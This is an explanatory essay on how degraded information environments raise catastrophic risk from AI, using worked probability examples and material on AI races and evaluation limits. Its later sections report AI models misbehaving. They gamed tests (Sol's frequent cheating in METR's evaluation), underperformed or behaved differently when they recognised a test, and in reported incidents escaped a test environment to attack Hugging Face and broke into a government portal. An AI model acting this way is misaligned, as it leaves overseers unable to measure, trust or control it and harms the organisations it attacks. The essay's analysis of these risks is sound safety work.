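# How degraded information environments affect catastrophic risk from AI

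## What is a degraded information environment?

An information environment is the set of sources, channels, institutions and habits through which people and organisations form their beliefs. For a minister deciding on an AI law, it includes official briefings, newspapers, company announcements, lobbyists and conversations with colleagues. The environment is degraded if true claims are harder to obtain, recognise, trust or act on in time. Misinformation is one cause, though much of the problem has nothing to do with falsehood. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intention behind them, and disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive.

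The people who build advanced AI, regulate it and compete over it act on what they believe about it. If those beliefs are wrong, or come too late, they may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. This concern grew out of work on epistemic security, which is a society's capacity to produce, protect and act on reliable information, especially under attack or in a crisis. Researchers in that field were mostly thinking of pandemics, political manipulation and financial panics, and only some of their work applies to AI.

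### Four ways it degrades

False claims can degrade an information environment. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), Elizabeth Seger mentions fraudsters who used deepfakes (AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person) of Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance broadcaster. One viewer put £76,000 into an investment fund that did not exist.

True information can also be missing or secret. Suppose a company tests an unreleased AI model, finds that it gives real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and keeps the result to itself. The company has not lied, but a government drafting safety rules is in much the same position as if the company had. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a guide from a network of media-support organisations, distinguishes "information integrity", the quality of content, from epistemic security, the stability of the system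 that produces knowledge. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the two apart, because everything published about the model could be accurate while the test result went unpublished.

Information can also arrive too late. An outside tester might discover a dangerous ability a week after the developer has put the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on the internet for anyone to copy. The finding would be correct and public, but nobody could recall the copies. Delay can also help false information spread. After an act of violence in the English town of Southport in 2024, officials were slow to report what had happened. According to Seger, made-up stories about the attacker's identity spread in the absence of official information and contributed to riots that summer. AI did not cause that delay, but the same thing could happen after an AI accident.

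Finally, people may not believe a claim even when it is true and widely available. Once everyone knows that deepfakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Seger's December 2022 magazine article, *Exploring epistemic security*, describes how plotters in Gabon justified a coup by claiming that a video was faked, and how similar claims helped clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. Seger also imagines a person who receives a text message warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, but has seen so many bots and fakes that their first reaction is to doubt it.

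It matters which of these has gone wrong, because fixing one may worsen another. Fact-checkers can correct a false claim, but they cannot check a test result that a company never published. A campaign that teaches people to suspect every video will protect some of them from fraud but lead others to ignore a real warning. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the same point about information systems in general, which it says tend to have several overlapping weaknesses.

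### Whose beliefs matter

Developers decide what to train, which tests to run, and whether to release a model. They have the most direct evidence about their own systems but much weaker evidence about their competitors'. Governments decide how to regulate AI, how to use it militarily, and how to respond to rival states. They rely heavily on developers for facts about AI systems, and they rely on intelligence agencies for facts about rivals. The public votes, protests, buys AI products, and decides whether to follow official advice in an emergency.

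According to Seger, decision-makers need good information from sources they trust, and the public must then be able to trust the decision-makers. A failure at either point is enough to undermine a response. CSER adds that collective action becomes less likely if the people involved do not agree on what the crisis is or whether the proposed response would work.

Most of the literature on epistemic security is about the public. That focus makes sense for a pandemic, where the outcome depends on whether millions of people wear masks and accept vaccines, but it fits AI less well. The public has no obvious equivalent of a mask against a system that has escaped its operators' control, and it influences AI mainly through politics, which is slow. A handful of engineers, executives and officials may make the decisions that matter. The information environment could therefore be terrible for voters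 and tolerable for the people in the laboratory, or the reverse, and the two situations would carry quite different dangers.

### Catastrophe, and what counts as a cause

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI will lead to mass death or to a lasting, large-scale loss of human control. Definitions vary. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area and recovery remains possible. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

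The main forms of catastrophic risk from AI are loss of control, deliberate misuse and war. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Misuse includes using an AI system to help design a pathogen or to attack the computers behind a power grid. War could result from rivalry over AI between nuclear-armed states, or from the use of AI within their armed forces. The nuclear case most worries the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to disaster. The board's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that heavy dependence on opaque AI systems in nuclear command could be a serious danger even if a human always makes the final decision.

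Most writers treat bad information as a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, because it does not kill people directly. The term comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts his definition, which also includes conditions that reduce people's ability to respond to a catastrophe. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity could survive it, but it might push governments to use nuclear weapons or to develop worse ones.

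In the notation of probability, let C stand for a catastrophe and D for a degraded information environment. Then D is a risk factor if

P(C | D) > P(C | not D),

with everything else held equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2% where information is good and 3% where it is poor. The degradation has raised the risk by half, or by one percentage point. If a disaster then happened, though, nobody could say for certain that it would not have happened anyway. This is one reason why the claim is so hard to test. Another is that "everything else held equal" is a condition that history never grants: countries with poor information tend to have other problems too.

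The line between a factor and a cause is not always this clear. In 2017, after two men had a shouting match on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus in London, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Seger uses the episode to show that a perceived danger alone is enough to set off a panic. A false report of a missile launch could in principle trigger a war in the same way, although the weapons would cause the deaths. Authors also disagree about how to classify the problem. Grey and Segerie list "epistemic erosion", the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction as AI-made content spreads, as a risk in itself, alongside mass unemployment. They use "risk amplifiers" for conditions such as competitive races, accidents and failures of coordination.

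### Where the idea comes from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to a 2020 Alan Turing Institute report by Seger, Avin and colleagues. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* defines an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. It identifies four themes. First, hostile actors and people who blunder can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Second, information is so abundant that attention runs short, and essential messages fail to reach the people who need them, even when those messages are true and published promptly. Third, closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges their views. Fourth, technologies that produce or filter content make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

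The evidence behind these themes came from workshops in which professionals with an interest in disinformation, technology and crisis response invented and worked through six scenarios: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state campaign of fake news, an economic collapse, an ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", where people can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each scenario, they mapped the adversaries, the people trying to contain the crisis and the public, and marked where somebody could intervene. Seger and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the workshops, including deterring people from spreading fabricated claims and helping people find trustworthy sources. None of the scenarios was about an AI system out of control. Workshops of this kind also can't show how likely a scenario is, or how much worse a badly informed society would fare in it. They can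 show that informed people find a sequence of events plausible, which is useful for planning but is weak evidence of risk.

Two years later, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made the link to existential risk explicit. Most arguments about AI and human extinction at the time assumed a hypothetical machine with at least human-level ability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI already in use could raise the risk. In one of their pathways, search engines and social networks earn advertising money from users' attention, so their operators train AI systems to select whatever keeps users engaged, which is often content that makes them angry. Users see more of what they already agree with, polarisation grows, and false stories travel further. Polarised voters then elect representatives who are less willing to compromise. Legislatures struggle to pass laws on pressing dangers, trust in institutions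 declines, and society gets worse at dealing with all existential risks. Deepfakes and the liar's dividend make each step worse.

The conclusion follows only if every link in this chain holds. The paper cites a body of earlier research for the early links, about platforms and polarisation. For the later links, from polarisation to failed legislation to a greater chance of catastrophe, it mostly offers reasoning about what may happen. The paper acknowledges this. It is a position paper, contains no estimates, and calls its rough comparison of the pathways speculative.

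In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of causes and effects, arrows lead from the information ecosystem to biological risk, environmental risk and a general box for political decision-making. None of them leads directly to the risk from a misaligned AI of human level or above. The diagram links that risk to relations between states, through an arms race in which developers cut corners on safety. Their argument is therefore chiefly that AI damages information and that damaged information makes *other* catastrophes more likely. Whether it also makes a catastrophe from AI itself more likely is a further question, and the diagram connects the information ecosystem to that risk only through the general box for political decision-making.

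Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), bases the argument instead on a threshold, the level of epistemic security that a society needs in order to prepare for the dangers it faces. As that threshold rises, a society can fall short even if its information is no worse than it was twenty years ago. Seger does not claim that the present state of information is especially dire, or that the threats to it will get much worse, so the common objection that rumour and propaganda are as old as politics does not defeat this version. It also applies naturally to AI, where rapid progress would leave less time to discover and correct mistakes. Testing it would require measuring both the threshold and the level that a society has reached.

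In September 2025 Demos, a British think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to develop four more hypothetical crises. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger 2026) describes the results. In one scenario, hostile states use rumours and deepfakes to provoke a bank run. In another, deepfakes blame a minority for a chemical attack by the far right. In the other two, a legal system can no longer verify its evidence, and a foreign power exploits its control of digital infrastructure. Again, none of the scenarios involves loss of control of an AI system. Seger writes that earlier exercises of this type anticipated failures of communication during COVID-19 and events like the Southport riots. It is hard to judge how predictive those exercises were without knowing how many of their scenarios did not come true.

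Outside this small field, the idea is best known by the phrase "threat multiplier". The board of the Doomsday Clock used it in January 2025, when it moved the clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025). The board called misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories "a potent threat multiplier" that greatly exacerbates the other dangers on its list, in a statement reprinted in Countercurrents' *Closer than ever* (2025). A year later, with the clock at 85 seconds, the board wrote in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that AI could speed up the disorder in the world's information ecosystem and undermine the factual public debate that nuclear war, pandemics and climate change demand.

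Nobody on the board has put a number on the multiplier, though a multiplier should have one. The clock's setting is also a collective judgement. A multiplier acts on something that already exists, so if AI posed no danger of catastrophe, false claims about it could not create one. How much bad information matters depends on how dangerous the technology is and on whether the people in charge would have acted better had they known more.

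There are at least six routes by which it could matter for AI:

- Developers or officials miss a warning, because evidence that a system is dangerous never reaches them or because they do not believe it.
- Nobody outside a company knows what its systems can do, so safeguards arrive after the danger does.
- A government or company overestimates a rival's progress and drops its own precautions in order to keep up.
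- Leaders in a military crisis take a fabricated or mistaken report for a real attack and strike back.
- Disinformation, or plain distrust, stops voters and legislators from agreeing on limits to dangerous AI.
- People hand so much of their judgement to AI systems that they lose the ability to notice and correct shared mistakes, including mistakes about AI.

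## How could mistaken beliefs about AI lead to a catastrophe?

Each of these routes depends on someone's decision. A company releases a model, a minister allows it, or a general orders a strike. Bad information adds to the risk only where it makes such a decision worse.

In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden (2024) attributes most of the existential risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) to mistaken beliefs about AI. Very few people want AI systems to seize power by violence, so if it happens, the most likely reason is that people underestimated the risk. He therefore thinks that excellent and trusted advice on how likely misalignment is would reduce the risk significantly.

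Later that year he put a rough number on this claim in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He writes that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", and that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. (Someone's beliefs are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) He says much the same about human extinction in general, since most powerful people don't want it and could probably stop the few who do. His estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a model or data, and it assumes that people who recognised the danger would act on it.

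### Why mistakes may not correct themselves

Finnveden doubts that people will correct mistaken beliefs about AI, although they usually find out when they are wrong. If the information environment gets bad enough, they may lose the judgement they need to recognise a better source, and keep their incorrect views. The Forethought essay argues that people often choose the truth if someone presents the choice clearly, but that those who start out badly informed can't tell which methods lead towards it. Some make honest mistakes. Others prefer convenient beliefs, and the confusion lets them hold these while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. New institutions can't fix this quickly, because they need years of good work before anyone has reason to trust them.

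He also suggests that timing matters, because people may welcome a new method of finding things out while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs. Once they know it contradicts them, they have a reason to oppose it. He offers these as plausibility arguments and admits they are less solid than his case for the importance of good beliefs.

A run of safe releases can lead people to underestimate the risk from AI. Suppose that each new AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Ten releases in a row would then pass without a disaster about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and many people would conclude that the worriers had been wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see this pattern in nuclear deterrence, where states have come to behave as if it will work forever because it has worked so far. They fear that apparent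 success in controlling advanced AI would breed the same complacency. With most technologies, an accident eventually leads people to correct the mistake, but after an accident that ended human control, it would be too late to do so.

### A regulator with two tests

A small calculation shows how poor information turns into risk. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a new AI system. Before any testing, it puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 5%, and it will halt the system if its estimate rises above 10%. For simplicity, assume that a dangerous system always causes a disaster if nobody halts it.

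The regulator has a good test, which catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged system is dangerous. It divides the probability of a correct flag by the probability of any flag:

P(dangerous | flag) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%.

That is well above 10%, so the regulator halts every flagged system. A disaster happens only if the system is dangerous and the test misses it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

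Now replace the good test with a degraded one, which catches 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 40% of safe ones:

P(dangerous | flag) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.030 / 0.410 ≈ 7%.

A flag no longer lifts the estimate above 10%, so the regulator never halts anything. The chance of a disaster is the full 5%, ten times what it was with the good test. The degraded test still flags more than half of the dangerous systems, but no result would change the regulator's decision.

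How much a test result tells us depends on how much more often the test flags dangerous systems than safe ones. A good test might flag dangerous systems nine times as often, and a degraded test only one and a half times as often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. It compares two hypothetical procedures that both succeed against 90% of dangerous models. One also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, the other against 85%. A single failure of the first procedure to provoke a model is better evidence of safety than five independent failures of the second.

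A degraded information environment can interfere with this calculation. If secrecy or delay keeps the test result from the regulator, its estimate stays at 5%. If officials distrust the laboratory that ran a good test, they may treat its flag as though it came from the bad one. Misinformation can also distort the starting estimate. If lobbyists have persuaded the regulator that only 1% of such systems are dangerous, a flag from the good test raises its estimate to only about 8%, and it lets the system through.

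The example also exposes a gap in Finnveden's wording. To prevent disasters, people need beliefs that distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. A regulator that understands its degraded test is perfectly calibrated, since it gives flagged systems a 7% chance of being dangerous and 7% of them are. It still runs the full 5% risk because it can't tell which systems are dangerous.

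### When people know the risk and go ahead

The 10% threshold has to come from somewhere. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous system and H the cost of halting a safe one. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, the regulator should halt it when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of stopping it:

p × M > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + M).

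A 10% threshold therefore means the regulator considers a miss nine times as bad as a needless halt. Kaur derives the same rule for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

Competition raises H. If a rival country is building a similar system and won't stop, the regulator's country might lose a market or a military advantage by halting, as well as a few months. Suppose this raises the threshold to 50%. A flag from the good test still means a 32% chance of danger, but that is now below the threshold, so the regulator lets every system through. The chance of a disaster is then 5% with either test.

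This regulator knows that a flagged system has almost a one in three chance of causing a disaster and proceeds anyway, so its decision doesn't rest on a mistaken belief. This illustrates the main objection to Finnveden's claim, which is that the people in charge may understand the danger and go ahead because of their incentives. Better information would then only give them a more accurate estimate of the risk they are taking. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model of two states that can race or pause. Under some conditions, both race even if they accept that a race will probably end in ruin.

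In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Finnveden writes that a state would stop races between its own companies if it saw a significant probability of AI takeover. He is less sure that states would stop racing each other, but he is "decently optimistic" that they would find a way if everyone involved put the probability at 20% or more.

One reason to share some of that optimism is that H and M are beliefs. Leaders have to estimate how much harm losing control of an AI system would do and how valuable it would be to build one first, and they can be wrong about both. Roussel and colleagues find that once states believe the harm is large enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing is in each state's self-interest. They stress that decisions depend on the perceived harm rather than the actual harm. They also argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters by researchers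 and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. This is decent evidence of what researchers and voters believe, but much weaker evidence of what the governments in the model believe, and they are the ones who would have to act.

How much a country loses by halting also depends on what its rival does, and the rival acts on its own beliefs. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. Suppose that regulators in both countries see the same flag, believe it, and know that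 the other believes it. Each now has some reason to expect the other to stop, so each risks less by stopping. If this lowers the threshold for halting from 50% to, say, 25%, a 32% chance of danger is enough to halt both systems, even though the test itself hasn't improved.

Experiments provide evidence that information about a danger affects whether people cooperate to avoid it, though this evidence comes from research on climate change. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which groups of players contribute their own money to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffers heavy losses. Players can coordinate to avoid the threshold if they know where it lies, but if they don't, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost certain. Even so, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than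 groups that face none, so a vague warning is better than no warning. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* also reports that people cooperate less when they don't know the threshold, and finds mixed results on whether it helps to tell them the probabilities of the possible thresholds.

These games leave out the main attraction of an AI race, a prize for crossing the threshold first, so they probably make cooperation look easier than it would be between the United States and China. But they do show that the same people, with the same money at stake, behave differently depending on what they know.

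Work on AI itself points in the same direction but is more limited. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that groups sometimes fail to cooperate because their members misjudge what they would gain from it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI races, concludes that the best outcomes depend on recognising the size of the challenge early, building trust over years, and eventually making agreements that each side can verify. Role-players don't lose an election or a war if they choose badly, so the games are weak evidence about real leaders.

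The objection narrows Finnveden's claim. Information can't restrain a leader who would go ahead at any odds, or one who cares only about winning and whose rival is certain to go ahead. It makes the most difference to people who think the risk is close to the most they would accept, or who would stop if they believed others would too. It is unclear how many important decisions fit either description, and more of the risk depends on that than on the exact quality of any test.

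### Too much alarm

In the examples so far, mistaken beliefs lead people to do too little about AI's dangers. People can also overestimate the dangers, and the harm from this may be large. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts AI will behave much like earlier technologies, argues that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if that prediction is right. It recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal.

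The regulator can also make this mistake. Suppose it thinks a miss would be 100 times as bad as a needless halt, which is not an extreme ratio if the miss is a catastrophe. It would then halt any system with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. With no test, it would halt every system, because each has a 5% chance. With the good test, it can allow systems that pass, because their chance of being dangerous is only 0.6%. With the degraded test, a system that passes still has a 3.4% chance, so the regulator halts every system whatever the result.

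The table gives the outcomes at all three thresholds, as shares of all the systems that the regulator examines.

| Regulator halts if the chance of danger exceeds | Good test: disasters | Good test: needless halts | Degraded test: disasters | Degraded test: needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

If a test is too weak to change a regulator's decision, the regulator will do what it would have done without the test, which is to halt everything if it is cautious and nothing if it is relaxed. Poor information therefore leads to disasters mainly where the default is to go ahead, such as when a company may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

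All of this assumes the regulator knows how bad its test is. If the cautious regulator mistakes the degraded test for the good one, it releases every system that passes, believing that the remaining danger is 0.6%. The chance of a disaster then rises from zero to 2%, so a cautious regulator is worse off with an unreliable test that looks reliable than with no test.

False alarms can lead officials to ignore real dangers later. Even the good test is wrong about two-thirds of the systems it flags, because safe systems are so much more common than dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 140, and 95 of those are safe. Five flags in a row would all be false alarms about one time in seven. After such a run, officials might decide that the test was broken, and if they then ignored half of its flags, the chance of a disaster would rise from 0.5% to 2.75%. Successful halts may not restore their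 trust either. When a regulator stops a dangerous system, no disaster follows, and the company can say that none would have followed anyway.

Correcting one mistaken belief may increase a different danger. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They point out that this complacency makes leaders underrate the risk of losing control, but also makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. A government that suddenly became convinced of AI's power might slow down its own companies if it had also learned that the technology was hard to control, but might otherwise consider bombing another country's data centres.

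### Mistakes that many people share

The regulator with the 50% threshold could still reduce the risk by gathering more evidence, such as a second good test whose errors are unrelated to the first's. If both tests flag the system, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 32% to 81%, enough for the regulator to halt it even under competitive pressure. Requiring both flags before halting a system lowers the chance of a disaster from 5% to just under 1%.

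A second test adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first, so after two reports of danger the chance of danger would still be 32%. The problem is more worrying when both reports are of safety. If the regulator treats them as independent, it concludes that the chance of danger is about 1 in 1,540. If the second only copies the first, the real chance is about 1 in 172, and the regulator has underestimated the danger by a factor of nine. Officials could easily make this mistake without anyone being dishonest, for example if a newspaper, a think tank and an adviser all told them that a model was safe and all three had read the same company announcement.

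Even a weak connection between sources uses up a good deal of their value. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect, to test questions that resemble one another. For a group of m similar items whose results have a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of items by it gives a rough count of how many independent ones they are worth. By this formula, 25 reports with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about seven independent reports. If the correlation is 1, they are worth one.

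Kaur also describes how every test could fail at once. Some AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. If a dangerous model follows a single strategy of behaving well whenever it detects a test, the results of all the tests depend on that strategy. Adding more tests, however varied they look, can't reveal more than the strategy allows.

Whether governments should prefer their own independent sources depends on how a disaster would come about. Suppose five countries can each build the same dangerous system, and any test they use misses danger 10% of the time. If all five rely on one shared test, there is a 10% chance that none of them sees the danger. If they run five independent tests, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. Independent tests are therefore much safer if one country's warning is enough to stop everybody.

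Suppose instead that each country acts only on its own test, and that one release anywhere is enough for a catastrophe. With a shared test, the chance that at least one country releases a dangerous system is still 10%. With five independent tests it rises to 41%, because any of the five could be wrong. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them decides for everyone. Independent sources make the problem worse unless the countries share what they find. If the five pooled their results and followed the majority, they would miss a dangerous system less than 1% of the time and would stop a safe one just as rarely. To do this, they would have to tell their rivals what their tests had found and believe what their rivals told them.

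## How reliable is the information about what AI systems can do and have done?

Unlike the imaginary regulator, real officials don't know how often the tests they rely on are wrong. Their information about a frontier system, one of the most capable of its time, starts with the developer's own tests. Outside evaluators may add to this if the developer gives them access. Officials also learn from accidents that somebody notices and reports.

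Governments often have to make decisions about AI before they have firm evidence of what it can do or has done. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". This review of the research, which experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, finds that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may introduce useless or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime.

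The review is an example of the delay. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The February judgement may still be right, because OpenAI (2026) was able to deactivate the unreleased model involved. But a minister who consulted the review that July would have read about an older generation of systems.

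### The limits of testing

Developers test models with red-teaming and with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between these test results and how useful or dangerous a system is in practice.

A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can score too high by finding shortcuts to the right answers without having the skill being tested. Scores can also be too low. In some experiments, models have done worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A realistic test of certain weapons-related skills might require the model to do some of the dangerous work, which testers have good reason to avoid.

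A sound benchmark can still miss errors that models make with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring, and restored limited access. The new tests are presumably better, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened.

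These weaknesses matter more for safety than for ordinary performance. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) explains that most AI research has to show that a system can do something, whereas safety research has to show that it won't do something, even under pressure. A few successes are enough to show that a model can write software, but testers need many trials without a failure to show that it never helps anyone build a weapon.

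Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 0.05 after about 3/p trials, at which point testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them made a single request, a failure rate of 1 in a million would produce about 700 failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which the evaluation gap puts in doubt.

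Independent checks would help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI safety and alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The study was a small pilot with one coder, and given its margin of error, up to 28% of such papers could cite a check of this kind. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly, so the researchers weren't hiding the weaknesses of their work.

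Outsiders would find it hard to check this information themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university can't build its own copy. Developers also withhold many details, sometimes for good reasons such as security, and use more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Some of the most troubling behaviour of 2026 came from internal models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal research model mainly drove the July attack. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards also broke into an Australian government portal in June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tests of the models on sale would not have covered either system.

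### One model, three measurements

A result from June 2026 shows how fragile even a careful outside measurement can be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need to do it, at which the model succeeds half of the time. METR estimates it by comparing human completion times with the model's success rates on a range of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not the time the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only a few minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

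Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. METR had to decide how to count the attempts where it caught the model cheating, and its estimate depended almost entirely on that choice.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
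| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be longer. If the evaluator excludes the four attempts with cheating, the model succeeds on three of six, or 50%, and the horizon is about as long as the tasks.

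None of the three ways to score attempts in which a model cheated is clearly right. METR's standard method, which counts them as failures, may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it may not have. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

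The difference would matter to anyone judging how dangerous Sol is. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The 270-hour figure would mean Sol could do half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

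METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but a long-term trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. And after METR's own test failed, its independent assessment relied partly on the developer's numbers, so a government that heard from both METR and OpenAI would not have had two separate sources.

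The terms of the work also limited METR's independence. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR writes that it understood this review to be about confidentiality and didn't change any conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. To its credit, METR disclosed these limits, but an evaluator with a more damaging result might not be free to do so.

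### Models that recognise a test

Cheating leaves traces that an evaluator can find. Models that detect a test and change their behaviour, the problem Kaur raised, are harder to deal with. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They caution that behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to everyday use.

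A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect their results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of trials. If the developer then retrains the model and testers see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of trials, they cannot tell from that result whether the model has become ten times safer or is as dangerous as before and now recognises 99% of tests.

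When METR tested Sol, the model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR found the model's visible bad behaviour reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts at concealment, it would probably detect something worse as well. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. It adds that no traditional test before release can settle the matter, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

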